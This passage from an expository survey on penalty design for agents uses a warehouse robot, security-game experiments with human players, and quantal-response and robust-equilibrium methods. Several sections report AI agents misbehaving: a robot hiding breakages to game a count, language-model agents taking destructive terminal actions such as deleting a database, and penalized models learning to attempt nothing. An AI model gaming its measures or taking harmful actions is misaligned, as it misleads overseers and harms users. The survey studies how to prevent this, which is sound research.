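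In the warehouse, a robot that hides a broken item and a robot that breaks nothing both record zero breakages, so the count again compresses two different behaviors into one score. The Riverraid result with longer training also fits, since the true reward rose with the proxy before it fell. Four proxies did no harm as networks grew, so the tendency has exceptions. The agents in these experiments were small networks playing games or steering simulated systems, so we can't infer from them how fast language models get worse.

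Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained small open language models from the Qwen3 family with and without a penalty for breaking rules, and measured how often they broke them. One test used TerminalBench, where the model carries out tasks by typing commands on a real computer system, and some commands are destructive, such as deleting a database. A model with 4 billion parameters took 3.71 harmful actions per episode when trained on success alone, and 0.66 when the reward also included a penalty for each harmful action.

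| Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 5 runs | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The model became safer without doing less. Part of the rise in productive actions may come from the training recipe, which also gives small rewards for following the rules. Both versions solved so few tasks that the result is little evidence of whether this kind of penalty would lower a capable model's success rate.

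Li and Shi also ran simpler tasks, such as checking a condition before acting, with models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Across that range, the penalized models broke almost no rules and still solved most tasks. This is the closest their study comes to varying the learner's strength under a penalty, but the range is narrow, and they picked the forbidden actions by hand. They call testing a highly capable model an important next step. A much stronger model might find a harmful command that the rules don't mention, and these experiments would not have revealed it.

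### A penalty with nothing else

Li and Shi also tested a penalty by itself. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, penalizing every proof step that caused an error and giving no reward for finishing the proof. Success fell to about zero in all three runs because the model could avoid errors by attempting nothing, which they call the inaction trap. Three signals without any penalty, such as a credit for reducing the number of goals left to prove, kept the model working in every run. Combining the penalty with such a credit failed in two runs and led to perfect success in the third.

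The warehouse calculation predicts this collapse. If the robot gets no task value, its payoff is −0.2p on the careful route, −p on the shortcut and 0 when idle, so it stands still at any positive penalty. The designer's model of the agent is right in this case, and the designer has just left out the reward that makes moving worthwhile.

A less obvious version of the trap can occur when the outcome reward is present but the learner is too weak to earn it. Li and Shi use a training method in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt counts by how far its score is from the group's average:

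advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i and G is the number of attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose there are four attempts, a success pays 3 and a violation costs 1. Two attempts give up at once, and two keep working and each commit one violation. If nobody succeeds, the scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1, the average is −0.5, and giving up has an advantage of +0.5. Training therefore teaches the model to give up. If one of the working attempts succeeds, the scores are 0, 0, −1 and 2, the average is 0.25, and giving up has an advantage of −0.25. (Li and Shi scale penalties and outcomes separately, which changes the numbers but not the point.)

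So a penalty that guides a capable learner can stop a weak one from trying, which is the opposite of the danger with stronger agents. A designer who tunes the penalty on a model that often succeeds could run into this problem when she moves to harder tasks.

A weak learner also can't respond to a reward for something it never tries. Li and Shi built a task in which the model had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped a step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The model never read the access file, so every method that relied on reward alone scored zero. One demonstration of the right steps raised success on new tasks to 100%. A best-response calculation would not have predicted this failure, because it assumes that the agent considers every available action.

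### Penalties that need a judge

Simple rules helped in these tests because a program could check them. In an airline customer-service task, most of the difficulty lay in what the customer wanted. When Li and Shi applied generic rules there, such as confirming before making a change, the model learned within a few rounds of training not to make risky changes at all. Rules taken from the airline's policy prevented this, but on average they did no better than training on the outcome alone.

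Li and Shi compared a fixed rule for detecting violations with a self-critic, in which the model judges its own violations. Both used the same penalty, in a consumer-service task with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. There were 0.38 violations per episode with the rule and 0.94 with the self-critic, a gap they attribute to the critic's false alarms, which came to about 6%. Average task success across three runs was 0.33 with the rule and zero with the critic, but the rule's standard deviation of 0.47 is what one complete success and two failures would give. Their statement that the rule was decisive in every run is therefore hard to accept for task success.

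Making the critic larger didn't solve the problem. Even when the researchers gave it the rules, it still missed almost all violations that can be detected only by remembering earlier steps, such as overwriting a file without having read it. BIRD found a related weakness in a stronger judge that rated robot videos. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 for high-scoring policies, nearly double the gap for weaker ones. A designer who relies on such a judge to set penalties gets a less reliable signal as her agent improves.

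Li and Shi's figures also warrant some caution. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls for its users and is the kind of agent the method is meant for. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction. The sixfold fall in harmful actions comes from five runs of one small model that solved about a tenth of its tasks. The inaction trap depends little on the figures because it follows from the payoffs.

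## How well do designs built for a noisy agent hold up?

In most of the calculations so far, the warehouse robot has taken whichever action gives it the most reward. People and half-trained programs do this less reliably. A designer can account for this by modeling an agent that sometimes errs and choosing the penalty by its average effect on that agent. The usual model is quantal response.

### The logit formula

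Let u(a) = R(a) − p × M(a) be the agent's payoff from action a after the penalty. The most common version of quantal response, the logit, gives each action the probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / (sum over listed b of exp(λu(b)))

The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher payoffs. If one action's payoff exceeds another's by d, the agent is exp(λd) times as likely to choose it. At λ = 1, an advantage of 1 makes an action 2.7 times as likely, and an advantage of 5 makes it about 148 times as likely. At λ = 0, the agent picks every action equally often. As λ grows without limit, the agent approaches a best response, splitting evenly between actions that tie for the highest payoff. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a λ fitted to payoffs in dollars is wrong for the same payoffs in cents.

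Psychologists and economists had used formulas like this for individual choices before Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought them into game theory in 1995. In their quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses noisily and accounts for the other players' noise. A penalty designer can compute her own choice carefully, so she needs to treat only the agent as noisy.

Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, give another way to arrive at the formula. Suppose the agent chooses its probabilities to maximize

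expected payoff + H/λ, where H = sum over a of P(a) × log(1/P(a))

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. The solution is the logit formula. It limits how much payoff the agent can lose to its own noise, though it doesn't limit the designer's loss. The agent could always take its best action, which has zero entropy, so its average payoff can fall short of the best one by at most H/λ. With three actions, H is at most log 3, so a robot with λ = 1 loses at most 1.10 on average.

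### A penalty for a noisy robot

The designer now weights her value for each action by its probability and looks for the p that makes

(sum over a of P(a) × V(a)) − c(p)

as large as possible. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, state the same problem with costs instead of payoffs. The leader can solve it if she knows both the follower's cost function and λ. Their method learns unknown costs from the follower's noisy choices, but takes λ as given.

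Her result no longer jumps by 12 when p crosses 5, because a small change in p shifts the probabilities only slightly. With many design choices the calculation can still be hard, since the objective may have several separate peaks. The warehouse designer has only one number to choose and can simply try them all. For a robot with λ = 1 she gets:

| Penalty p | Chance of careful | Chance of shortcut | Chance of idle | Designer's average result |
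|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% | −4.24 |
| 8 | 90.7% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 0.59 |
| 11.5 | 97.1% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.31 |
| 20 | 88.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

At the old optimal penalty of 5, the robot takes the shortcut about half the time. It loses only 0.02 on average compared with its best action, but the designer gets −4.24 instead of the 1.75 she computed for a perfect chooser. Raising the penalty makes the shortcut rarer, but it also brings the careful route's payoff closer to that of standing idle, so the robot idles more often. The designer's result peaks at p of about 11.3 and is nearly flat around there, so using the round figure of 11.5 lowers it by less than 0.001.

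So a designer who allows for noise leaves a margin above 5 without being told to. The margin adds to the cost of the penalty, and its size depends on λ.

### When the designer has the wrong λ

The designer's best penalty for the robot first rises and then falls as λ increases. At λ = 0.01 the robot chooses almost at random, and a penalty barely changes what it does. Each unit of penalty then adds about 0.02 to the designer's payoff through better behaviour but subtracts 0.05, so her best choice is p = 0. At λ = 0.1 the robot responds enough to make a large penalty worthwhile, and the best one is about 29.9. The best penalty falls to about 11.3 at λ = 1 and about 5.9 at λ = 10.

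The table shows what happens when the designer tunes the penalty to one value of λ and the robot has another.

| Penalty, and the λ it suits | Robot with λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (λ = 0.01) | −2.82 | −4.25 | −9.78 | −10.00 | −10.00 |
| 29.9 (λ = 0.1) | −3.69 | −1.20 | −0.49 | −0.40 | 0.51 |
| 11.5 (λ = 1) | −3.15 | −2.30 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
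| 5.9 (λ = 10) | −2.99 | −3.16 | −2.21 | 1.70 | 1.71 |

Suppose the designer fits λ to an untrained robot, gets 0.01 and sets no penalty. As the robot learns to tell good payoffs from bad ones, its λ rises and her result falls from −2.82 to −10, although the robot has gained no new actions. With a penalty of 11.5, a rising λ makes the robot take the careful route more often, and her result improves slightly. The outcomes differ because the robot's best response is the shortcut when there is no penalty and the careful route when the penalty is 11.5. A designer who expects her robot to improve can check its best response without knowing λ.

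Overestimating λ is dangerous too. The penalty of 5.9 leaves a margin of only 0.72 between the careful route and the shortcut. That is enough for a robot with λ = 10, but a robot with λ = 1 takes the shortcut a third of the time.

### Pirates, doors and human players

Researchers have mostly used security games to test designs for noisy agents on people. In these games, a defender has too few guards to cover all her targets, so she commits to guarding each one with a certain probability. An attacker sees these probabilities and chooses a target. Guarding a target more heavily works like a penalty, since it lowers the attacker's expected gain from choosing it.

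In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010), Pita, Jain and colleagues based their game on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and each player chose one door to rob. A player who chose an unguarded door won between 1 and 10 points, and one who met a pirate lost between 1 and 10. The pirates had their own gains and losses for each door. The players, engineering students at the University of Southern California, started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and earned $13.09 on average. Including follow-up tests, 218 people played 2,960 games.

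The researchers compared several ways of placing the pirates. DOBSS, which the airport used to schedule its guards, assumes that the attacker chooses perfectly and breaks ties in the defender's favour. Their design, COBRA, assumes that the attacker may choose any door within 2.5 points of the best, which covered three or four of the eight doors. It places the pirates to do as well as possible against the choice that is worst for the defender. COBRA also allows for people's tendency to assume that all events are about equally likely until they see evidence. A weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the attacker's belief about the guards leans towards equal probabilities.

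In one of the four payoff tables, with the exact guard probabilities shown to players, the defender lost an average of 0.33 points per game using a version of COBRA and 2.19 using DOBSS. In another table under the same conditions, DOBSS beat every other design by a statistically significant margin. Apart from a zero-sum table, this was the one in which an attacker's small mistakes harmed the defender least. Pita and colleagues later found settings of COBRA that beat DOBSS there too, but only after seeing the first results.

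When players could see the true probabilities, a version of COBRA that kept α at 0.37 or 0.54 did better in two tables than the version that set it to zero. This counts against the theory behind α, which implies that α should be zero when players have nothing left to misjudge. COBRA may have worked for a reason other than the one its designers had in mind.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), introduced designs based on quantal response and on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risky gains and losses. They report that these designs outperformed the leading contender. The quantal-response design became known as BRQR. Its fitted λ was 0.76, which means the modelled adversary is about 2.1 times as likely to choose one door over another if its expected payoff is 1 point higher.

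### Does a model of the noise help at all?

A year later, *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) presented MATCH, a design with no λ that did as well as or better than BRQR in most games. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker errs. If an attacker's choice gives him a payoff d lower than his best option would, the defender's result may fall by at most β × d. The designer picks β, and the researchers used 1 throughout.

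In the warehouse, taking the shortcut instead of the careful route lowers the robot's payoff by 0.8p − 4 and the designer's by 12. With β = 1, the rule requires the robot to lose at least 12, so p must be at least 20. Standing idle instead of taking the careful route lowers the robot's payoff by 6 − 0.2p and the designer's by 2, so p can be at most 20. MATCH therefore sets p = 20, where the robot's payoffs match the designer's own values. With β = 2, the penalty is 12.5, close to the 11.5 for a robot with λ = 1.

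Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against BRQR with 363 online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played 8,823 games with eight gates and three guards. The games used 104 payoff tables. Four came from the earlier work, but the two designs placed the guards almost identically in those. The researchers chose the other 100 from 1,000 generated tables, ranging from cases where the designs nearly agreed to cases where they differed greatly. MATCH did as well as or better than BRQR in over 90% of the tables. BRQR therefore rarely won, but the 90% includes tables with no clear winner, so it doesn't show how often MATCH won.

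MATCH still performed better after the researchers re-estimated λ from much more data, even though they never tuned β. Its advantage therefore does not seem to come from a badly fitted λ.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the payoff was wrong instead of the noise. BRQR assumes that people noisily compare expected values, which means multiplying each reward and penalty by its probability. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the expected value of target t with a plain weighted sum:

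w₁ × (chance of a guard at t) + w₂ × (reward at t) + w₃ × (penalty at t)

Fitting the weights to the choices of 33 people in 10 games gave −9.85 for guarding, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Ten more percentage points of guarding therefore deterred players about as much as 6.6 extra points of penalty. For a player who compares expected values at a gate with a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and a guard present three times in eight, ten points of guarding would be worth only 2.7 points of penalty. By this measure, the players cared much more about whether they would be caught than about how large the penalty would be.

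The next test compared the predicted choices with what players did in 100 separate payoff tables. Expected value with λ = 0.76 fitted the players' choices in 8% of the tables, and the weighted sum fitted in 51%. A version with five weights, which also included the defender's gains and losses, fitted in 44%.

SU-BRQR, which uses the weighted sum in place of expected value, still did better than MATCH overall, beating it in 13 of 22 payoff tables and losing in one. MATCH improved when the researchers gave it information from the human model as well. They tried replacing expected value with the weighted sum, using the human model to choose β, and doing both.

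| Comparison on 22 payoff tables | SU-BRQR better | SU-BRQR worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH with β = 1 | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| MATCH with the weighted sum | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| MATCH with a chosen β | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| MATCH with both | 5 | 3 | 14 |

With both changes, the two approaches performed almost equally well. SU-BRQR's advantage seems to have come more from knowing what players pay attention to than from treating their choices as random.

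Nguyen and colleagues also tested the designs on current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, who chose more rationally than the online workers. SU-BRQR, still using the weights learned from the workers, did significantly better than a design for a perfectly rational attacker. Its advantage over MATCH was more limited. This is the closest these experiments come to replacing the agent with a stronger one. But the experts, like the workers, could only choose one of a handful of marked targets, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a more skilled player finds an attack that isn't on the list.

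All four papers also come from one circle of researchers and have Milind Tambe as an author. Most of the comparisons used variants of the same eight-target game with small stakes. The finding that BRQR beat its rivals held for about a year, as did the finding that MATCH beat BRQR.

### A value of λ that doesn't stay fixed

Fitting λ to a person describes how that person chooses under particular conditions, but a trained program's λ may change with further training. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add an entropy term to the objective, much like the H/λ above, so that the learner keeps trying different actions. Engineers often shrink that term as training proceeds, which raises λ in the formula. Even without such a term, a learner's estimates of its payoffs usually become more accurate with experience, so it mistakes a worse action for a better one less often.

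How noisy a learner looks also depends on how close its options are in value. A robot with λ = 1 seems almost perfectly rational at p = 11.5, where the careful route is worth 5.2 more to it than the shortcut. At p = 5, the same robot seems to choose between them at random. If the designer watches it only at p = 11.5, she sees about one shortcut in 187 choices and will need a very long record to estimate λ precisely.

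### Noise is not a substitute for unknown actions

Modeling an agent's mistakes with the logit formula doesn't prepare a designer for actions she didn't list, because the formula divides all the probability among the listed actions.

The robot described earlier can hide a broken item at a cost of 5.5 to itself, which leaves it a payoff of 4.5. If hiding is not on the designer's list, she sets p = 11.5 for a robot with λ = 1 and expects a payoff of 1.31. At that penalty the careful route gives the robot only 3.7, so a sharp robot hides every time and she gets −10.58. The robot with λ = 1 hides 68% of the time, and she gets −6.81. The penalties that keep a sharp robot from hiding lie between 5 and 7.5, and the margin she added to protect against noise puts hers well above that range.

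Even if she knew about hiding, she could do little about it with the penalty alone. The best penalty for the noisy robot would then be about 6.8, and her average result would be about −4.6, because the robot often chooses wrongly between options worth nearly the same to it. A sharp robot at the same penalty would take the careful route and give her 1.66. In this case, noise makes her result worse at every useful penalty, so she does better if the robot becomes sharper, as long as she has listed everything it can do.

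### Fifty versions of the shortcut

The way she divides up the actions can also mislead her. Suppose a second engineer describes the same warehouse and robot but lists the shortcut as 50 slightly different paths, each with a task value of 10 and one broken item.

At λ = 1 and p = 11.5, the shortcut in the original description has a weight of exp(−1.5) = 0.22, against 40.4 for the careful route and 1 for standing idle, so its probability is 0.5%. With 50 copies of the shortcut, the combined weight is 11.2 and the probability is 21%. The designer's predicted result drops from 1.31 to −1.16. Transport economists call this the red bus, blue bus problem. Painting half of a city's buses blue should not make people give up their cars, but the logit formula predicts that some will.

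The right description depends on how the robot chooses. If it first decides between the shortcut and the careful route and then picks a path, the short list is better. If it samples among individual movements, the long list may be more accurate, since a robot with fine control of its wheels has many more ways of going wrong than of going right. A value of λ fitted with one list will generally be wrong for the other, so the designer has to choose the list before fitting λ. This problem doesn't arise with a robot that always picks the best action, because copies of a bad action don't make it any better.

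### Keeping only the order

The experiments suggest that designers can easily be wrong about the shape of the noise as well as its size. *Monotonic Maximin* (2013), by Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, therefore drops the formula and λ. It assumes only that the agent is at least as likely to choose an action with a higher payoff as one with a lower payoff, and equally likely to choose actions with equal payoffs. The leader then chooses the design that gives her the best result against the worst behaviour these assumptions allow.

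Some restriction is necessary because quantal response in its most general form can fit any behaviour. Earlier theorists had proposed four conditions that a reasonable version should meet: every action has some chance of being chosen, the probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs, raising an action's payoff raises its probability, and actions with higher payoffs are more likely than those with lower ones. Jiang and colleagues use only the last condition but show that adding the other three would not improve the guarantee, because for any design, some response function that meets all four comes arbitrarily close to the worst case.

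The worst case has a simple form. It is always an agent that picks equally often among its top K actions and never takes the rest, for some K. So the designer needs to check only as many cases as there are actions. In the warehouse, where her values before the cost of the penalty are 2 for careful, −10 for the shortcut and 0 for idle, the cases are:

| Penalty p | Robot's order, best first | Top action only | Top two equally | All three equally | Worst case, less the cost of p |
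|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | shortcut, careful, idle | −10 | −4 | −2.67 | −10.20 |
| 8 | careful, shortcut, idle | 2 | −4 | −2.67 | −4.40 |
| 10 | careful, then shortcut and idle tied | 2 | ruled out by the tie | −2.67 | −3.17 |
| 20 | careful, idle, shortcut | 2 | 1 | −2.67 | −3.67 |

The best guarantee comes at p = 10, the lowest penalty at which the shortcut gives the robot no more reward than standing idle. The guarantee is poor because the assumption allows for a robot that chooses at random. But the penalty does well against less extreme robots, giving the designer 1.50 with a perfect chooser and 1.25 with one at λ = 1, only 0.06 less than a penalty tuned to that λ would give. Ordinary maximin would be useless here because it allows for any behaviour. Its worst case is that the robot takes the shortcut whatever the designer does, so it recommends no penalty.

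The paper compares the design with the standard one in a three-target game where the defender has one guard. The standard solution puts the guard on the second target 64% of the time, which makes all three targets equally attractive to the attacker. The defender gets 3.51 if the attacker breaks the tie in her favour, but −3.80 if he picks evenly, as the assumption requires when payoffs are equal. Most of the standard solution's apparent value therefore came from the favourable tie-break. Monotonic Maximin puts the guard on the three targets 37%, 53% and 10% of the time and guarantees her −3.65, while ordinary maximin gets −4.38.

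Jiang and colleagues also simulated random games with six targets and three guards, testing each design against the worst attacker the assumption allowed. When the two sides' payoffs were unrelated, the defender's payoff averaged 0.37 with their design. It averaged 0.099 with the logit design, with λ set at 0.5, the best of several values between 1/32 and 8. The averages were 0.007 for MATCH and −0.026 for ordinary maximin. In games with twelve targets, the logit method predicted an average payoff of 0.67 for its design, but the design got 0.05 against the worst attacker.

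Monotonic Maximin was certain to win the first comparison because it is by definition the best design against that attacker. The size of its lead is informative, but it doesn't show that the design would beat SU-BRQR or MATCH against people, since the simulations had no human players. Adding random errors to the attacker's payoffs, so that his choices no longer followed the order exactly, reduced the lead, and large errors eliminated it. The computation is also slow, taking 446 seconds for ten targets, compared with a tenth of a second or less for MATCH and the standard solution. A faster version that enforces the order only for the attacker's top few actions gives up some of the guarantee.

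Dropping λ doesn't remove the dependence on the list of options. If the robot can hide breakages by giving up 5.5 in reward, it does so at p = 10, because hiding earns it 4.5 and the careful route earns it 4. The designer then gets −10.50. Listing the shortcut as 50 separate paths damages the guarantee even more than the logit prediction. A robot that chooses at random then takes one of the shortcuts 96% of the time, and the designer's best guarantee is −10, at a penalty of zero. The new list leads her to give up a penalty that works well for any reasonably rational robot.

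The assumption about order can also fail for trained programs. A model that has never tried the best-paying action gives it no probability, as happened with the language model that never read the access file. The assumption also allows for random behaviour, which is unlikely in a well-trained robot, so much of the caution is unnecessary. Gan and colleagues exclude random behaviour by assuming only that the agent takes some action that pays it almost as much as its best one.

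## How much protection comes from guarding against every near-optimal response?

A designer who distrusts every formula for the agent's mistakes can limit their size instead. She picks a tolerance δ and assumes only that the agent takes some action whose payoff is less than δ below its best. She then chooses the penalty with the best worst case over all such actions. Gan and colleagues call the solution a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium. In the notation used so far:

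BR_δ(p) = all a in A with R(a) − p × M(a) > (best payoff at p) − δ

guaranteed value of p = min over a in BR_δ(p) of V(a) − c(p)

In the warehouse, the careful route gives the robot 0.8p − 4 more than the shortcut. With δ = 1, the shortcut drops out of the near-optimal set once 0.8p − 4 ≥ 1, or p ≥ 6.25. At p = 6.25 the robot's payoffs are 4.75 for the careful route, 3.75 for the shortcut and 0 for idling, so only the careful route is near-optimal. The designer gets 1.69, 0.06 less than the 1.75 she would get at p = 5 if the robot broke the tie in her favor. Each further unit of tolerance adds 1.25 to the penalty and lowers her payoff by another 0.0625.

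The tolerance covers more than carelessness. Suppose the robot chooses perfectly, but the designer misjudges each of its payoffs by less than 0.5. She may underrate its best action and overrate another, so the robot's choice can look up to 1 worse than the best one in her figures, and p = 6.25 still works. The tolerance also covers some impatience. If the robot incurs the penalty only at a stocktake 10 days later, 6.25 is still worth at least 5 to it for any daily discount factor of 0.978 or more. Gan and colleagues present this as the main advantage of the approach, since the leader needn't know why the follower falls short of its best response.

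### How much tolerance can the designer afford?

The strict inequality in the definition of BR_δ(p) ensures that a best design exists. If the set also included actions exactly δ worse than the best, there would be no smallest penalty that works, just as with the pessimistic value. With the strict inequality, Gan and colleagues prove that a δ-robust equilibrium exists for every δ above zero in games where both sides have finitely many actions and the leader commits to probabilities. They also note an inconsistency in an earlier design of this kind by Pita and others, in which the follower effectively breaks ties against the leader inside the tolerance but in her favour at its edge.

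How much tolerance a design can absorb depends on what Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap, written Δ. For each of the agent's actions, the designer finds the penalty that makes it best by the widest margin over the next-best action. The gap is the smallest of these margins. Suppose p can be anywhere from 0 to 50:

| Action | Best penalty for inducing it | Its payoff there | Next-best payoff | Margin |
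|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortcut | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| careful | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| idle | 50 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The gap is therefore 4. For any δ below Δ, with the leader's payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Gan and colleagues prove that

guaranteed value ≥ (value of the ordinary optimum) − δ/Δ

where the ordinary optimum assumes a perfect follower who breaks ties in her favour.

The proof blends two designs. In the warehouse, these are the ordinary optimum, p = 5, and the penalty that makes the wanted action best by Δ = 4, which is p = 10. The second design gets a weight of δ/Δ, which is a quarter when δ = 1, so the blended penalty is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.25. Because the robot's payoffs are linear in p, the careful route leads by at least a quarter of Δ, or 1, at this penalty. The theorem assumes that the second design gives the leader her lowest possible result, here −12.5, so it allows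 for a loss of about 3.6. The actual loss is 0.06, because p = 10 gives her 1.50, nearly as much as p = 5.

If Δ is above zero, the guaranteed value approaches that of the ordinary optimum as δ shrinks to zero. It varies continuously with δ while δ is below Δ, but can jump once δ reaches Δ or exceeds it. In the warehouse, the designer sets p = 10 for a tolerance of 4, which guarantees her 1.50. At any higher tolerance, no penalty can rule out both the shortcut and idling. Her best option is then to rule out the shortcut and accept that the robot may stand idle, which lowers her guarantee to about −0.50.

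This smoothness holds only when the designer recomputes the best design for each δ. With a fixed penalty, her payoff still drops sharply at some point. At p = 6.25, a robot willing to give up 1.01 may take the shortcut, which leaves her with −10.31. Guarding against near-optimal responses moves that drop further from the robot's expected behaviour, at some loss to her, and she has to guess how far is enough.

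Even with an extreme design, the designer can't avoid guessing how far from optimal the agent's response may be. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both the ordinary optimum and the maximin design, which allows for any behaviour, fall at least a quarter of the payoff scale short of the robust design.

### Protecting a limit instead of a result

Some designers care mainly about a limit that nobody may break. For example, an engineer may stop a physical system before it has fully settled and still need its safety limits to hold. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, require the leader's constraints to hold for every response within δ of the follower's best. But they evaluate the leader's objective at an exact best response, using the one she prefers if there are several.

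In their first example, the leader wants to make a nonnegative number x as small as possible. The follower picks the largest y he can, up to 1 + x/10, and the leader needs y to be at least 1 − x/10. If he chooses perfectly, x = 0 works, since he picks y = 1. If he may fall 0.1 short, he could pick 0.9 and break her constraint. She then has to raise x to 0.5, so that his best choice is 1.05 and his worst permitted choice, 0.95, just meets her limit. She could rule out small deviations with three routes, but here he can choose any number in a range, so she has to leave room for them.

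Suppose the warehouse designer requires that no trip break more than half an item on average. At δ = 1 she again needs a penalty of about 6.25. At δ = 5 she needs one just above 11.25, and this design has a value of 1.44 under the method. But idling is now also within the tolerance, and an idle robot meets her limit while giving her −0.56, which is therefore her guarantee under the δ-robust equilibrium. Besançon and colleagues also offer a stricter version that protects the objective as well as the constraints, and in the warehouse it agrees with the δ-robust equilibrium except exactly at the boundary.

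They also define the radius of near-optimal feasibility, which is the largest tolerance δ at which some design still meets every constraint. If the designer can't set p above 20, the radius is 12, because the careful route beats the shortcut by 12 at that penalty. A designer who doesn't know what δ should be can at least judge whether her robot might plausibly give up 12.

These guarantees can be hard to compute. Even finding a leader strategy within 1/(2n) of the best δ-robust one is NP-hard, where n is the number of follower actions, according to Gan and colleagues. Their exact method takes time that roughly doubles with each added action. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2020), in *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems*, find that adding this kind of robustness usually leaves a problem in the same complexity class. The two results are compatible because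 Besançon and his co-authors start from bilevel problems that are already hard, while Gan and colleagues start from simple games whose ordinary optimum is easy to find. Three warehouse actions are easy to handle, but a robot with 10 actions in each of 20 places has 10²⁰ fixed policies.

### Keeping a margin

Wu and colleagues start from the design instead of the agent's errors. They divide the possible reward allocations into regions according to which response is best for the follower. An interior-point allocation lies strictly inside a region whose response gives the leader her highest possible payoff. Its margin is the largest c such that any change to the rewards totalling c keeps the allocation in that region. If the follower misperceives the rewards by a total of less than c, the leader still gets her highest payoff.

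In the warehouse, the careful route's region runs from p = 5 to p = 30, so a penalty of 6.25 has a margin of 1.25. The largest margin is 12.5, at p = 17.5, where the designer gets 1.13. Wu and colleagues search for the largest margin because spending within the budget doesn't reduce their leader's payoff.

As the first grid showed, a safe allocation exists only if the leader has budget to spare. She earns her own payoff in exactly the places where she can add reward for the follower, so if she uses spare budget to add the same small amount at each place, she adds a small multiple of her payoff to the follower's. The follower then breaks every tie in her favour, as the robot did when the warehouse designer gave it 1% of her result.

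### What does the margin guarantee against noise?

The same allocation also limits the harm from a noisy follower whom the leader has wrongly treated as rational. Wu and colleagues let him maximize his payoff plus τ times the entropy of his choices at each step, so τ plays the role of 1/λ. The leader then keeps at least the fraction

1 − 2τ log|A| / (b(1 − γ))

of her optimal payoff. Here |A| is the number of actions available in each state and γ is the follower's discount factor. The remaining symbol, b, is the amount by which his best total payoff exceeds that of the best fixed policy that isn't a best response. The proof has three steps:

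1. A choice among |A| actions has an entropy of at most log|A|, which adds up to at most log|A|/(1 − γ) over the follower's discounted future. The proof therefore lets noise cost him at most 2τ log|A|/(1 − γ).
2. His noisy behaviour is equivalent to a mixture of fixed policies. Each one that isn't a best response costs him at least b, so their combined weight is at most the cost in step 1 divided by b.
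3. The leader gets her full payoff from the rest of the mixture, and at least zero from these.

With τ = 0.01, b = 1, γ = 0.9 and 5 actions, log 5 is about 1.61, so the subtracted term is 2 × 0.01 × 1.61 / 0.1 = 0.32 and the leader keeps at least 68%. The factor of 2 is unnecessary because, as with a quantal-response agent, noise reduces the follower's payoff by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ). Without that factor, the leader keeps at least 84%. At γ = 0.99, however, both versions of the formula are negative, so neither gives a guarantee.

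The bound can be very loose. At p = 11.5 and λ = 1, the careful route leads the next-best option by 3.7. For a single choice the factor 1 − γ drops out, and the first two steps show only that the robot leaves the careful route at most 59% of the time, but the actual rate is 2.9%. The third step doesn't apply to the warehouse, because the designer gets about −10, not zero, when the robot takes the shortcut.

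### Near-optimal on average

Wu and colleagues also prove that the leader keeps at least the fraction 1 − δ/b when the follower's payoff is within δ of its best on average. A follower who mixes can therefore include a bad action as long as he takes it rarely enough, whereas the follower in Gan and colleagues' model picks a single action, which must be near-optimal.

The difference matters at p = 6.25, where the robot scores 1 less on the shortcut than on the careful route. A robot that never takes an action more than 0.5 below its best stays on the careful route. A robot that only has to stay within 0.5 of its best on average can take the shortcut on half its trips, leaving the designer with −4.31. To guard against the second robot, she would need a penalty of about 17, and even then she could guarantee herself only about 0.5. A designer who sets δ from a robot's average score is measuring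 its average shortfall, so she shouldn't use that figure in a calculation that assumes a limit on every action.

### How did the margin do in simulations?

Wu and colleagues compared the largest-margin allocation with the one a standard solver returned, on the two larger grids and the network with decoys. On each problem, the two designs have the same computed payoff against a perfect attacker. The attackers in the table are noisy, which neither design took into account.

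| Problem (payoff against a perfect attacker) | Noise τ | Standard design | Largest-margin design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-by-6 grid (0.433) | 0.01 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| 6-by-6 grid (0.433) | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| 10-by-10 grid (0.495) | 0.01 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| 10-by-10 grid (0.495) | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
| Network (0.655) | 0.01 | 0.446 | 0.655 |
| Network (0.655) | 0.1 | 0.407 | 0.583 |

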